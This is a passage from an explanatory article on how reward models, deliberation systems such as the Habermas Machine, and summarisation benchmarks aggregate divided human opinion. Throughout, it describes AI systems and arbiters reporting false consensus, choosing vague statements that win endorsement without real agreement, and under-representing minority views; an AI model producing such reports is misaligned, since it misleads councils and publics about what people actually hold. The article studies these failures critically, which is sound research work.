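Borda-like fitting can contradict the majority even when majority preferences form no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red collects 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6, so training favours red. Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. Such scores exist here, with blue above red and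 red above green, but Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't find them.

Red may still be a sensible recommendation, since nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favor options many people rank second helps explain why some chatbots' answers feel like "the safe average". But an arbiter that treated the top-scoring option as the majority's choice would be wrong about these five people.

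The choice of comparisons can also decide the result. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about cycles in general, and the empty site shows how large the effect can be. If the data contain no comparisons between the clinic and the park, the park scores highest, and the model predicts that 85% of residents prefer it to the clinic, when only 40% do. Omitting the comparisons between the park and housing instead puts housing first, and omitting those between housing and the clinic puts the clinic first. In each case the scores fit the remaining two majorities perfectly, so the omission can't be detected from the fit. Whoever selects the comparisons therefore has much the same power as a chair who sets the order of votes.

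### How a deep split becomes indifference

For the town with the cycle lane, the best-fitting scores are about 0.05 for building it, 0 for the trial and −0.05 for scrapping the plan. The model predicts that 53% of residents prefer building to scrapping, which is almost exactly right. It would give the same scores to a town where nobody cared about the cycle lane and each resident picked building on a whim 52 times in 100.

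A single score therefore hides a deep split even when it predicts the majority accurately. A better formula alone would not fix this, because both towns would produce the same pooled comparisons, with a 52 to 48 split on every pair. A developer could tell the towns apart only by recording who made each choice, asking the same people again, or asking how strongly they felt.

Real training data are often sparser still, with at most one labeller for each pair of answers. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that fitting then gives the highest score to an answer that beats all the others, because every recorded result is 1 to 0 and that answer has a perfect record. The paper offers this as a reason RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical faults.

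However, the winner in such data is only the winner among the recorded choices. Suppose the council asks one randomly chosen resident about each pair of options for the cycle lane. Building then beats both alternatives in only 27% of cases, the trial does so in 25%, and scrapping in 23%. In the remaining 25%, the three answers form a cycle in which each option beats one alternative and loses to the other, although the town's majorities do not. A reward model trained on many similar questions can average out some of this noise, but doing so again reduces a divided population to an average.

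### More detailed models expose more conflict

In a reward model, a language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a score. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score.

Suppose the embedding encodes only whether a proposal for the empty site is housing or a public amenity. The park and the clinic then share one score. On average, 55% of the comparisons between housing and an amenity favour housing, and the model can fit that figure exactly. The cycle disappears, because a cycle needs at least three distinguishable options, but the model can no longer represent the residents' preference for the clinic over the park.

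Dong and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. They compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows the true share of labellers for every pair, and show that the reward model's extra error is exactly the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss is the information lost when the embedding treats different answers as the same.
- The agreement cost is the misfit that remains because no set of scores can match the shares that the embedding lets through.

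In the town with the empty site, a model that distinguishes all three uses has only agreement cost, while one that merges the park and the clinic has only embedding loss. The merged model's total error is only 8% larger. Under a mild condition on how embeddings grow, a finer embedding reduces the lower limit on embedding loss and raises the lower limit on agreement cost. Error divides into the same two parts in direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

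The experiments used joke ratings (the Jester dataset), rankings of types of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. Training the embedding and the scores together does not reliably find that size. In a simulation with ten rounds of joint updates, the total error grew.

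A rising agreement cost does not prove that there are more majority cycles. In the town with the cycle lane, the three majorities of 52% have a loop sum of 0.08 instead of zero, which creates a small agreement cost without any cycle. The experiments do show that real preferences conflict with a single score in ways that a coarse model conceals. A developer who chooses the embedding size only for the best fit may therefore end up with a model that cannot distinguish the answers people disagree about.

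### How likely cycles are among generated answers

The previous section reported that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as an AI system generates more options for a fixed group of judges. Liu and colleagues also proved a stronger result, that with any fixed number of labellers, three or more, the chance of at least one cycle among the answers approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With only three answers, the chance is about 6% in their simulation. Dong and colleagues incorrectly describe the theorem as a result about a growing number of annotators rather than answers.

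The theorem makes the same assumptions as the result about Condorcet winners. Each labeller independently draws a strict ranking of all the answers from a distribution called the Luce model, and the answers differ in popularity only within limits. The model gives every answer a weight. A labeller fills the ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to its weight.

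These assumptions fit real labellers poorly. Nearly everyone ranks answers with plain errors low, and people who share a political outlook or a taste in style don't rank answers independently. Liu and colleagues note that labellers typically rank only a few answers. A cycle may also be harmless. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with a majority of 51% to 53%, so there is still a correct majority winner to report.

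Even the assumption that each labeller has a settled ranking is doubtful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people had scored answers to similar prompts. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated in PRISM, and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these gaps may be reasonable responses to differences between the prompts. But if many are not, a cycle in the labels may reflect passing moods rather than a conflict between people with settled preferences.

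Developers who see a cycle in their data therefore have some reason to treat it as an error. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, looks for clusters of contradictory labels. If these conflict with a reward model trained on data that people have verified, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible when the question has a right answer and a labeller was careless. But if the labels came from residents of the town with the empty site, the same cleaning could remove evidence of a genuine cycle before training.

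### When people accept more than one answer

A single winner can also conceal agreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge chatbot answers to questions about matters such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 questions had three candidate answers, and three participants judged every answer to it as acceptable or not. Because they could accept all of the answers or none, the study recorded approval, which rankings cannot capture.

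On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical corporate advice, but two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business custom. A system that kept only the most accepted answer would discard the second one.

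| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it was the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Questions on which a majority accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

Answer A seems far ahead if each question has one winner, but its lead disappears when every answer accepted by a majority counts. Part of that lead may come from how ties were broken. On 44 of the 107 questions, two or all three answers tied for the most acceptances, so the winner was chosen by an arbitrary rule.

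Each question had only three raters, and participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one majority-accepted answer. The observed 79% therefore cannot show that the accepted answers reflect distinct viewpoints shared by groups of Malaysians. Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons to show this, and present only a few examples.

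The study better supports a simpler finding, that in 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one answer to the same question. Asking participants to pick the best answer would have concealed this. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their results concern how developers collect and count judgments, not what a trained system does with them.

### From a score to a false report

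The mathematics applies most directly to an arbiter that uses the score as its verdict. Suppose a system drafts 20 statements, scores them with a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons, and publishes the highest-scoring one as "what residents want". Nobody can tell from the score whether that statement won a majority, came out of a cycle, or narrowly won in an evenly divided town. A system that keeps only the scores therefore has no basis for saying that the statement is what residents want.

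A chatbot that reads all 100 rankings for the empty site can count the preferences for each pair of options and report that the majorities form a cycle, even if its developers used a reward model to train it. A reward model can score that answer too. Labellers who disagree about parks and clinics may all agree that it is the most accurate summary, in which case a single score represents their preference correctly.

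The theory therefore shows that a single score cannot represent division, but not that a language model given the opinion data would misreport it. Training could still push a chatbot towards false reports if labellers preferred a clear verdict to an accurate account of a split. Researchers would have to study labellers to learn whether they have this preference, and test chatbots on populations whose opinions are already known to learn what the chatbots report.

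### Models that keep the disagreement

Some preference models avoid the loop problem by giving up the single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each answer as an arrow in two or more dimensions. In two dimensions, an answer beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three evenly spaced arrows therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Arrows of suitable lengths and directions can reproduce all three majorities for the empty site exactly.

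Zhang and colleagues tested this model on four artificial datasets in which answers beat each other in a cycle because each comparison used a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. No consistent ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 67% is the most any single score could achieve. On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, the advantage was only 1.3 percentage points with the larger of two base models, so developers who look only at such tests have little reason to switch.

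Extra dimensions don't guarantee that a model will learn a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used data in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. Models first learned the dominant answer, which brought their accuracy to 75%, and only later learned the cycle. A two-dimensional version of Zhang and colleagues' model never learned it.

Other methods give each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without including which standard each label followed. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop showed that the pooled labels followed conflicting standards.

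That version describes each answer's scores by an average and a spread. It can show that an answer is disputed, but it can't represent a majority cycle because it always predicts that the answer with the higher average will win. Comparisons alone may also not be enough to determine the spread, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows an answer's scores to have several separate peaks, which could represent opposed groups more accurately than one average with a wide spread. The paper illustrates these peaks for a single answer to a single prompt.

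Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot through a game between two models, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. Liu and colleagues show that if there is no Condorcet winner, a fully trained model will vary its answers. For the empty site, it would recommend the park 50% of the time, the clinic 30% and housing 20%. A council that asked once would still get one confident recommendation, and would have to ask repeatedly to discover the division. For the cycle lane there is a Condorcet winner, so the model would always recommend building it, although 48 of the 100 residents like that option least.

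## Experiments with AI systems that write group statements

Much of the experimental evidence on group statements comes from Google DeepMind, where researchers have built two systems that write them. Both use a reward model that takes in one person's opinion and predicts how that person would judge a text, unlike the pooled reward models described in the previous section. The systems combine these predictions only at the last step, so until then they retain the information that a group is divided.

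### Scoring drafts for each member

Bakker and colleagues built the first system in 2022. Each member of a group of four or five people in the UK wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model used these opinions to write 16 drafts of a group statement. A reward model then estimated how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system returned the draft with the highest average estimate.

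On about half of the questions, members of the group started on different sides. In 40.8% of those divided rounds, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. In the other 59.2%, none of its statements had everyone's support. Publishing one of those statements as the group's unanimous view would have been a false claim, and it is the misuse that Bakker and colleagues warned about.

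The researchers also tried choosing the draft with the highest expected agreement from its least satisfied group member, instead of the draft with the highest average across the group. Participants' ratings did not differ reliably between the two rules.

In another test, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions for some statements, without telling anyone. The members left out agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So a statement can omit a member's opinion without seeming any less well written. People outside the group are even less likely to notice the omission, because they have no opinion of their own to look for in the statement.

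### How the Habermas Machine works

The second system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how rational people might reach agreement through discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. One round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

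1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner by the Schulze method. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to obtain several winners.
5. The members rate and rank those winners, and the Schulze method picks one from their real rankings.
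6. The members privately write critiques of it. The system writes revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rate and rank these too.
7. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

This procedure always returns a statement and has no outcome to indicate that a group lacks common ground. The language model always writes drafts, the voting rule selects a winner even if the group dislikes every draft, and the last step offers a choice between two texts. The members' ratings would show this dislike, but the statement doesn't include them.

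The language model could draft a statement that reports a disagreement, such as "we could not agree about the cycle lane", and members might rank it first because it is accurate. But they can only choose that statement if the model writes it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later essay by several of the same researchers, reports that the system had no special mechanism for making the drafts varied or representative. It only avoided proposing exactly the same draft more than once.

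An operator in a hurry might also stop after step 4, when the "election" consists entirely of predictions and no one has seen a statement. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that teaches people to draft widely acceptable policies, used GPT-4.1 to predict people's positions on two policies from interview transcripts. The predictions were right 82% of the time on average. If errors at that rate were independent, all five predictions would be correct in only 37% of groups of five. The two systems do different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the election's predictions, but they are a good reason to ask the members before reporting what they endorse.

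### Do people prefer the AI system's statements?

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. To compare the Habermas Machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

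The AI system's statements were longer than the mediators' (about 126 words to 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI system's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

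These mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system beats a skilled human. It is also weak evidence of consensus, because someone can prefer one statement to another while disagreeing with both, and two people can prefer the same statement for opposite reasons.

The critiques made members like the statements more. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

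### Most groups stayed divided

Participants also rated their agreement with a plain claim about each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions. These ratings are much better evidence of agreement because the claim stays the same while the group statement changes.

In the three main sets of groups, members disagreed at the start in 803 of 1,047 rounds, or 77%. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after the system wrote a statement for them, so about 61% were still not unanimous. The test for unanimity was lenient, since a member who slightly agreed counted as on the same side as one who strongly agreed.

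Tessler and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides, which grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, a three-to-two split is a gap of 20 points and a four-to-one split is a gap of 60, so one member switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points. The average change is therefore equivalent to one such switch in every five rounds.

Reading other people's opinions does not seem to be enough to cause this movement. In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and the gap did not change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI specifically. Either way, the process seems to create some real agreement. If all five members hold the same position afterwards, an arbiter can truthfully report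 that those five agree, even if they disagreed an hour earlier.

Agreement within a small group doesn't show that the rest of the town agrees, because small groups are often unanimous by chance. In a population split 80 to 20, about a third of randomly chosen groups of five would be unanimous. Even in the town with the cycle lane, which splits 52 to 48, about 6% would be. A council that collected statements from unanimous groups could therefore find many cases of agreement in a divided town.

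The choice of questions may also matter. The researchers removed questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments, and participants had no real decision at stake. Groups that argue over a local road closure or a religious site might be harder to bring together.

Tessler and colleagues also recruited a more representative sample of 200 people, who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region, and had them discuss the same nine questions in small groups. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly moved towards a more open asylum policy, but reporting that it had reached a consensus on asylum would overstate the result, because only 51% supported easier entry after the discussions.

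### How much weight the minority received

Critics often worry that a group statement will ignore the minority. Tessler and colleagues tested this by turning each text into an embedding, the list of numbers introduced in the previous section. For each question, they drew a line between the embeddings of two sentences, one agreeing with the claim and one disagreeing. They then placed every opinion and group statement along the line and estimated the mixture of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position.

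Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority, minority members objected, and the revision moved towards them.

This is good evidence that the system does not simply repeat the majority's opinion. But the measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed with the claim. The line also shows only where a statement falls between the two sides. "Most of us want the lane, but two of us oppose it" and "We support a cautious approach to the lane" might have the same position, although a reader could learn only from the first that the group is divided.

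Giving the minority more weight can even make a false report more likely, because it moves the text towards a compromise that may be nobody's first choice, such as the one-year trial of the cycle lane.

### Endorsing a text, agreeing on an issue and agreeing on an action

The study's results are easy to misread because they could describe three kinds of agreement.

| What people might agree on | How Tessler and colleagues measured it | What they found |
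|---|---|---|
| The text | Members rated, ranked and compared statements | They preferred the AI system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time |
| The issue | Members rated a fixed claim before and after | Unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set |
| An action | They did not ask members to commit to a plan | No result |

The claims about issues were often about policy, so they are closer to action than the statements are. But a person can agree that the minimum wage should rise without agreeing on an amount or a date. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as a precursor to collective action, and their experiment covers only that earlier stage.

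The first two kinds of agreement can occur separately. After 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement best expressed their current view, but after 60.3% they said that their view had not changed. So in at least about 27% of cases, someone whose view had not changed chose the group's text over their own original opinion. An arbiter that counted these people as having changed their minds would exaggerate what the discussion had achieved.

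Participants could have chosen the group's text for innocent reasons. They had only five minutes to write their opinions, and the system may have expressed some of those opinions better than they did. Endorsing the statement is also related to agreeing on the issue, since participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the others' initial positions. Endorsement therefore seems to be a weak sign of some agreement on the issue.

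### How vague wording wins support

Vague wording is one way to raise endorsement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five residents discuss the cycle lane. Three want to build it and two want to scrap the plan. An AI system writes three drafts, and the residents would rate their agreement as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Draft | The three who want the lane | The two who oppose it | Average | Lowest |
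|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We should build the lane." | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| "We should scrap the plan." | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |
| "We want a high street that is safe for everyone and good for local shops." | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All five residents support the third draft because it leaves out the lane. One resident reads "safe for everyone" as a reason to build the lane, and another reads "good for local shops" as a reason to keep the parking spaces. The residents endorse the same words but remain split three to two on the issue and have no plan they all accept.

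A system that maximises average agreement and one that protects the least satisfied member both choose the vague draft. This may help explain why Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rules, although they did not test that explanation.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose "We should build the lane", because three of the five rank it first. Rankings therefore offer some protection against vagueness when the majority is firm, but the winning statement then uses "we" for a position that two of the five reject. If just one of the three prefers the vague draft, that draft beats each of the others by three to two.

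None of these experiments tested the effect directly. A direct test would give the same group a vague and a specific version of a statement and compare how many members endorsed each. It would then ask each member what the statement commits the group to. If the vague version won more support but its supporters gave incompatible answers, the extra support would not be agreement on the issue.

The outside panel found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that the system did not win by using empty phrases. But a statement can be clear overall and still be vague on the point in dispute. In the later essay, Tessler and colleagues warn that using the procedure with much larger groups and maximising endorsement could produce short, bland statements with little substance. That fits the example, because a statement that must satisfy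 more people can safely contain fewer specific claims.

*Agora* comes closest to a method for measuring the problem. Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to write policies that would win as much predicted support as possible, and offered a bonus to those whose policies won the most. They scored the policies separately for specificity, justification, and how well they acknowledged other perspectives. Students who could hear recordings of people explaining their positions acknowledged more viewpoints in their policies than students who saw only the levels of support. Because the experiment did not vary how vague the policies were, it cannot show how much support vagueness wins. But the same scoring method could show whether a system's statements become less specific as their support rises.

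### Critics and replies

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine's design guarantees agreement, whereas a real discussion can end with the two sides discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that the system misrepresents Habermas, who asks people to be open to agreement but recently described consensus as "unattainable".

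The objection is right about the procedure but goes too far about the text, since a statement could say that the members disagree. Palomo Hernández also says that the designers define fairness as maximising average agreement across the group, but this criticism is out of date. That was the main method in the 2022 system, whereas the Habermas Machine combines rankings and never adds up how strongly people agree.

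Alessandro Volpe (2025) also draws on Habermas, and questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion. On this view, participants need to be able to contest how a system represents them. The Habermas Machine lets them criticise a statement, but only once, and they cannot stop the revised statement from being issued in the group's name.

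Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, makes the most direct charge of false consensus. In "Computation and Deliberation", a commentary for *Communications of the ACM*, he asks whether the system merely finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions in place. He points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without such evidence, he argues, it is hard to tell whether the system supports democratic engagement or creates an "illusion of consensus".

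The before-and-after ratings partly address his complaint. If the system had only found wording that people could accept, participants' positions on a separate, fixed claim should not have moved. On average they did move, but only modestly, and in most groups the tension remained. The later essay also cites surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. These surveys are relevant to his complaint, but they don't show how participants felt about each other.

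Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the *Science* paper. They write that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because they think it came from a fair process. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". The later essay develops the idea by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and the participants could then criticise, revise or reject it.

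This is a good defence of the system's purpose, but it makes the endorsement figures weaker evidence of consensus. If some people endorse a text because they agree with it and others because they think the process was fair, a high rating does not distinguish between them. A member who says "yes, that is a fair account of our dispute" has not accepted the majority's position. The defence works in public only if the statement describes the dispute, because readers of a text that says only "we believe" cannot tell that there was a disagreement to settle.

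The essay also proposes a way to include 1,000 people that could make this problem worse. The researchers suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the results into a final statement. Suppose that 600 people want the cycle lane and 400 oppose it, with six supporters and four opponents at every table. If each table's statement supports the lane and omits the opponents, the second stage receives 100 statements in favour and none against. The final statement could then report unanimous support for the lane even though 40% of participants oppose it.

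According to the essay, participants could inspect the statements at every level. Inspection would help if each statement recorded how many people disagreed with it, or if someone compared the final text with the original opinions. Reading only the tables' statements would reinforce the false impression of consensus.

### Finding agreement or writing it

In their position paper *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should have a more limited role, helping people deliberate without making judgments or generating conclusions for them. Their proposed systems would prompt people to reflect, group thousands of comments by opinion, and keep discussions civil. The systems could also look for agreement among the positions people had taken, but people would decide what followed from it.

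Whether a system finds agreement or generates it affects how its report can be checked. If residents write their own proposals and vote on them, as they do on the opinion platform Polis, a claim that 80% support a proposal can be checked against its wording and the vote count. If an AI system writes a new sentence that combines everyone's opinions, nobody has endorsed that sentence until residents are asked about it. The Habermas Machine asks them in steps 5 to 7, but a summariser that reads the comments and publishes "residents agree that..." does so without asking residents whether they agree.

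In practice, the distinction between sorting people's opinions and writing statements for them is unclear. Enríquez and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine as an example of AI identifying emerging consensus, although its language model writes every statement. Sorting opinions also requires judgment, and they acknowledge that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views.

A system that searches for the most popular statement can also select a vague one. A resident can write "we all want a safe high street" just as an AI system can, and that sentence may well receive more votes than any proposal about the lane. The count will be accurate, but the council will mislead people if it presents the result as support for a particular plan.

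### What fairness guarantees cover

Blair and Larson (2025) have tried to build fairness into the writing of the statement in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They object that the Habermas Machine holds its vote only after the language model has written the drafts, which lets the model control which statements people can vote on.

Blair and Larson's alternative treats writing as a series of choices, one word or part of a word at a time. A language model represents each person and assigns a probability to every possible next word. They use the probability that a person's model gives to a whole statement to measure how well the statement fits that person's views. They apply this measure in two ways.

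The first method produces a lottery over complete statements. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected scores, which prevents anyone's expected score from being near zero. Blair and Larson prove that this lottery is in the "core". This means that if any group, say 48 out of 100 people, could assign its 48% share of the probability to any statements it liked, it could not make one member better off without making another worse off.

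In the cycle lane example, this guarantee means that if each camp's models give almost no probability to the other camp's statement, and no third statement appeals to both, the lottery returns "build the lane" about 52% of the time and "scrap the plan" about 48% of the time. That is fair to both camps before the draw. But a council that sees only one draw cannot tell that the town is divided, as with Nash learning, so the arbiter would also have to publish the probabilities.

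The second method looks for the statement whose lowest score from any one person is as high as possible. In Blair and Larson's tests, it did better for the least satisfied person than several other methods, including the Habermas Machine. This is useful protection for a minority, but that person's score may still be very low. The method returns the statement anyway, so it has the same gap as the Habermas Machine's procedure. The scores also come from language models that stand in for people, so someone still has to ask the people themselves.

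Zaghouani proposes a more direct remedy. Every draft would have to represent the main groups of opinion, include at least one criticism from a minority, and contain a "tension" line that names any unresolved conflict of values. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and a draft would become the group's statement only after they ratified it. For the cycle lane, a draft might say that residents want a safe high street with thriving shops, but 52 want to build the lane and 48 want to scrap the plan.

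Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for others to test. A sentence about disagreement might reduce support for a statement by reminding people of what they are giving up, or it might win support from people who want an accurate record. If it reduces support, a system that chooses statements by endorsement alone will tend to drop the sentence, so designers would have to make it a requirement.

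## Benchmark tests: what models say about opinion data that are already known

The experiments with group statements measured whether people liked a text. When testers already have a record of everyone's opinions, they can also check whether a model describes those opinions accurately. The largest collection built for this purpose is DeliberationBank. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced it in October 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026.

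### Whose opinions reach the summary

The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, which the researchers call representativeness, and on how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was.

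The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.125 equals one point on the original rating scale. Averaged over the four qualities, GPT-5-mini scored highest at 0.622 and Qwen3-0.6B lowest at 0.550, a difference of about 0.6 points on the original scale.

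The researchers defined minorities in two ways to test whether the summaries neglected them. For the first, they took two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and recruited 1,000 new participants for each question. Participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans counted as a minority. For the second, software turned each opinion into an embedding and flagged roughly the most isolated tenth. On tariffs, the software searched separately among people with positive, negative and neutral views.

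| Who counted as a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in people's lives | Average gap on all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion differed from most | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 | Not measured |
| People whose opinion the software flagged as unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

Each gap is how much lower the minority's representativeness score was. Across the ten questions together, every model had a gap of between 0.031 and 0.040. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was about 0.001, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result. The bias is consistent but modest, since a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale.

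Some of the measured neglect of minorities may also come from the judge, DeliberationJudge. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48), though the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached just 0.20. If DeliberationJudge misses unusual opinions in a summary more often than common ones, its scores will exaggerate the neglect.

### Why a low score does not prove a false report

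A low score means that a summary captured somebody's opinion poorly. This is a separate fault from making a false claim about the population, and a summary can have either one alone.

Suppose a summary of opinion in the town with the cycle lane says that 52 residents want to build the lane and 48 want to scrap the plan. A resident who opposes the lane because it would displace a weekly market might rate this summary poorly, although everything in it is true. Another summary might say that residents broadly support the lane, though some worry about parking and trade. Many opponents would see their reasons included and might rate it well, although it misrepresents nearly half the town.

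The two definitions of a minority also have little to do with who would lose a vote. One used software to find unusual opinions among people with the same view of tariffs, so it flagged someone who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. On the AI question, it flagged someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, a comment that a summary could omit without inventing a consensus. The other definition covered people who said they differed from most Americans. They were guessing what others thought, and one of them had written only that more data was needed. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%.

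The tariff data could support a more direct test, because they include each participant's stance. Testers could count the two sides and check whether each summary names the right majority and gives a fair idea of its size. The published gaps measure how well summaries cover individual opinions, so they don't show how often a model misreported the majority or its size.

### Settling the verdict before writing

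*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to scoring claims about the whole group. The study used film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, where critics openly contradicted each other about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films.

Their method takes the job of combining opinions away from the model that writes the summary:

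1. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records whether the critic liked the plot, the script, the performances and other aspects.
2. A formula finds the set of verdicts on the film that disagrees as little as possible with all the critics taken together.
3. The model under test turns these verdicts into sentences and then into a paragraph.

The researchers compared this with asking the model to combine all the reviews into one summary. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the results from 1 to 10. The two most relevant scores are contrast, which measures whether the summary makes disagreements explicit, and prevalence, which measures whether it conveys how common each opinion is.

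| Model | Contrast, reviews fused directly | Contrast, verdicts settled first | Prevalence, reviews fused directly | Prevalence, verdicts settled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The method substantially improved the small Llama models' results, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. The Llama gains are hard to attribute to less false consensus in particular, because those models often produced incomplete or garbled summaries when they had to combine the reviews themselves.

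The formula may partly explain GPT-5's decline. Suppose six critics praise a film's plot and four dislike it. The verdict "good plot" conflicts with four critics and "bad plot" with six, so the formula, which adds up the disagreements, favours "good plot". In this simple case the result is the same as a majority vote, although Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, and the writing model receives nothing about the other four critics. Only an exact tie would produce a mixed verdict. A council that used such a formula on the cycle lane would pass on only "build" and omit the 48 opponents, so it would do better to pass on the counts.

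### Asking a model instead of the public

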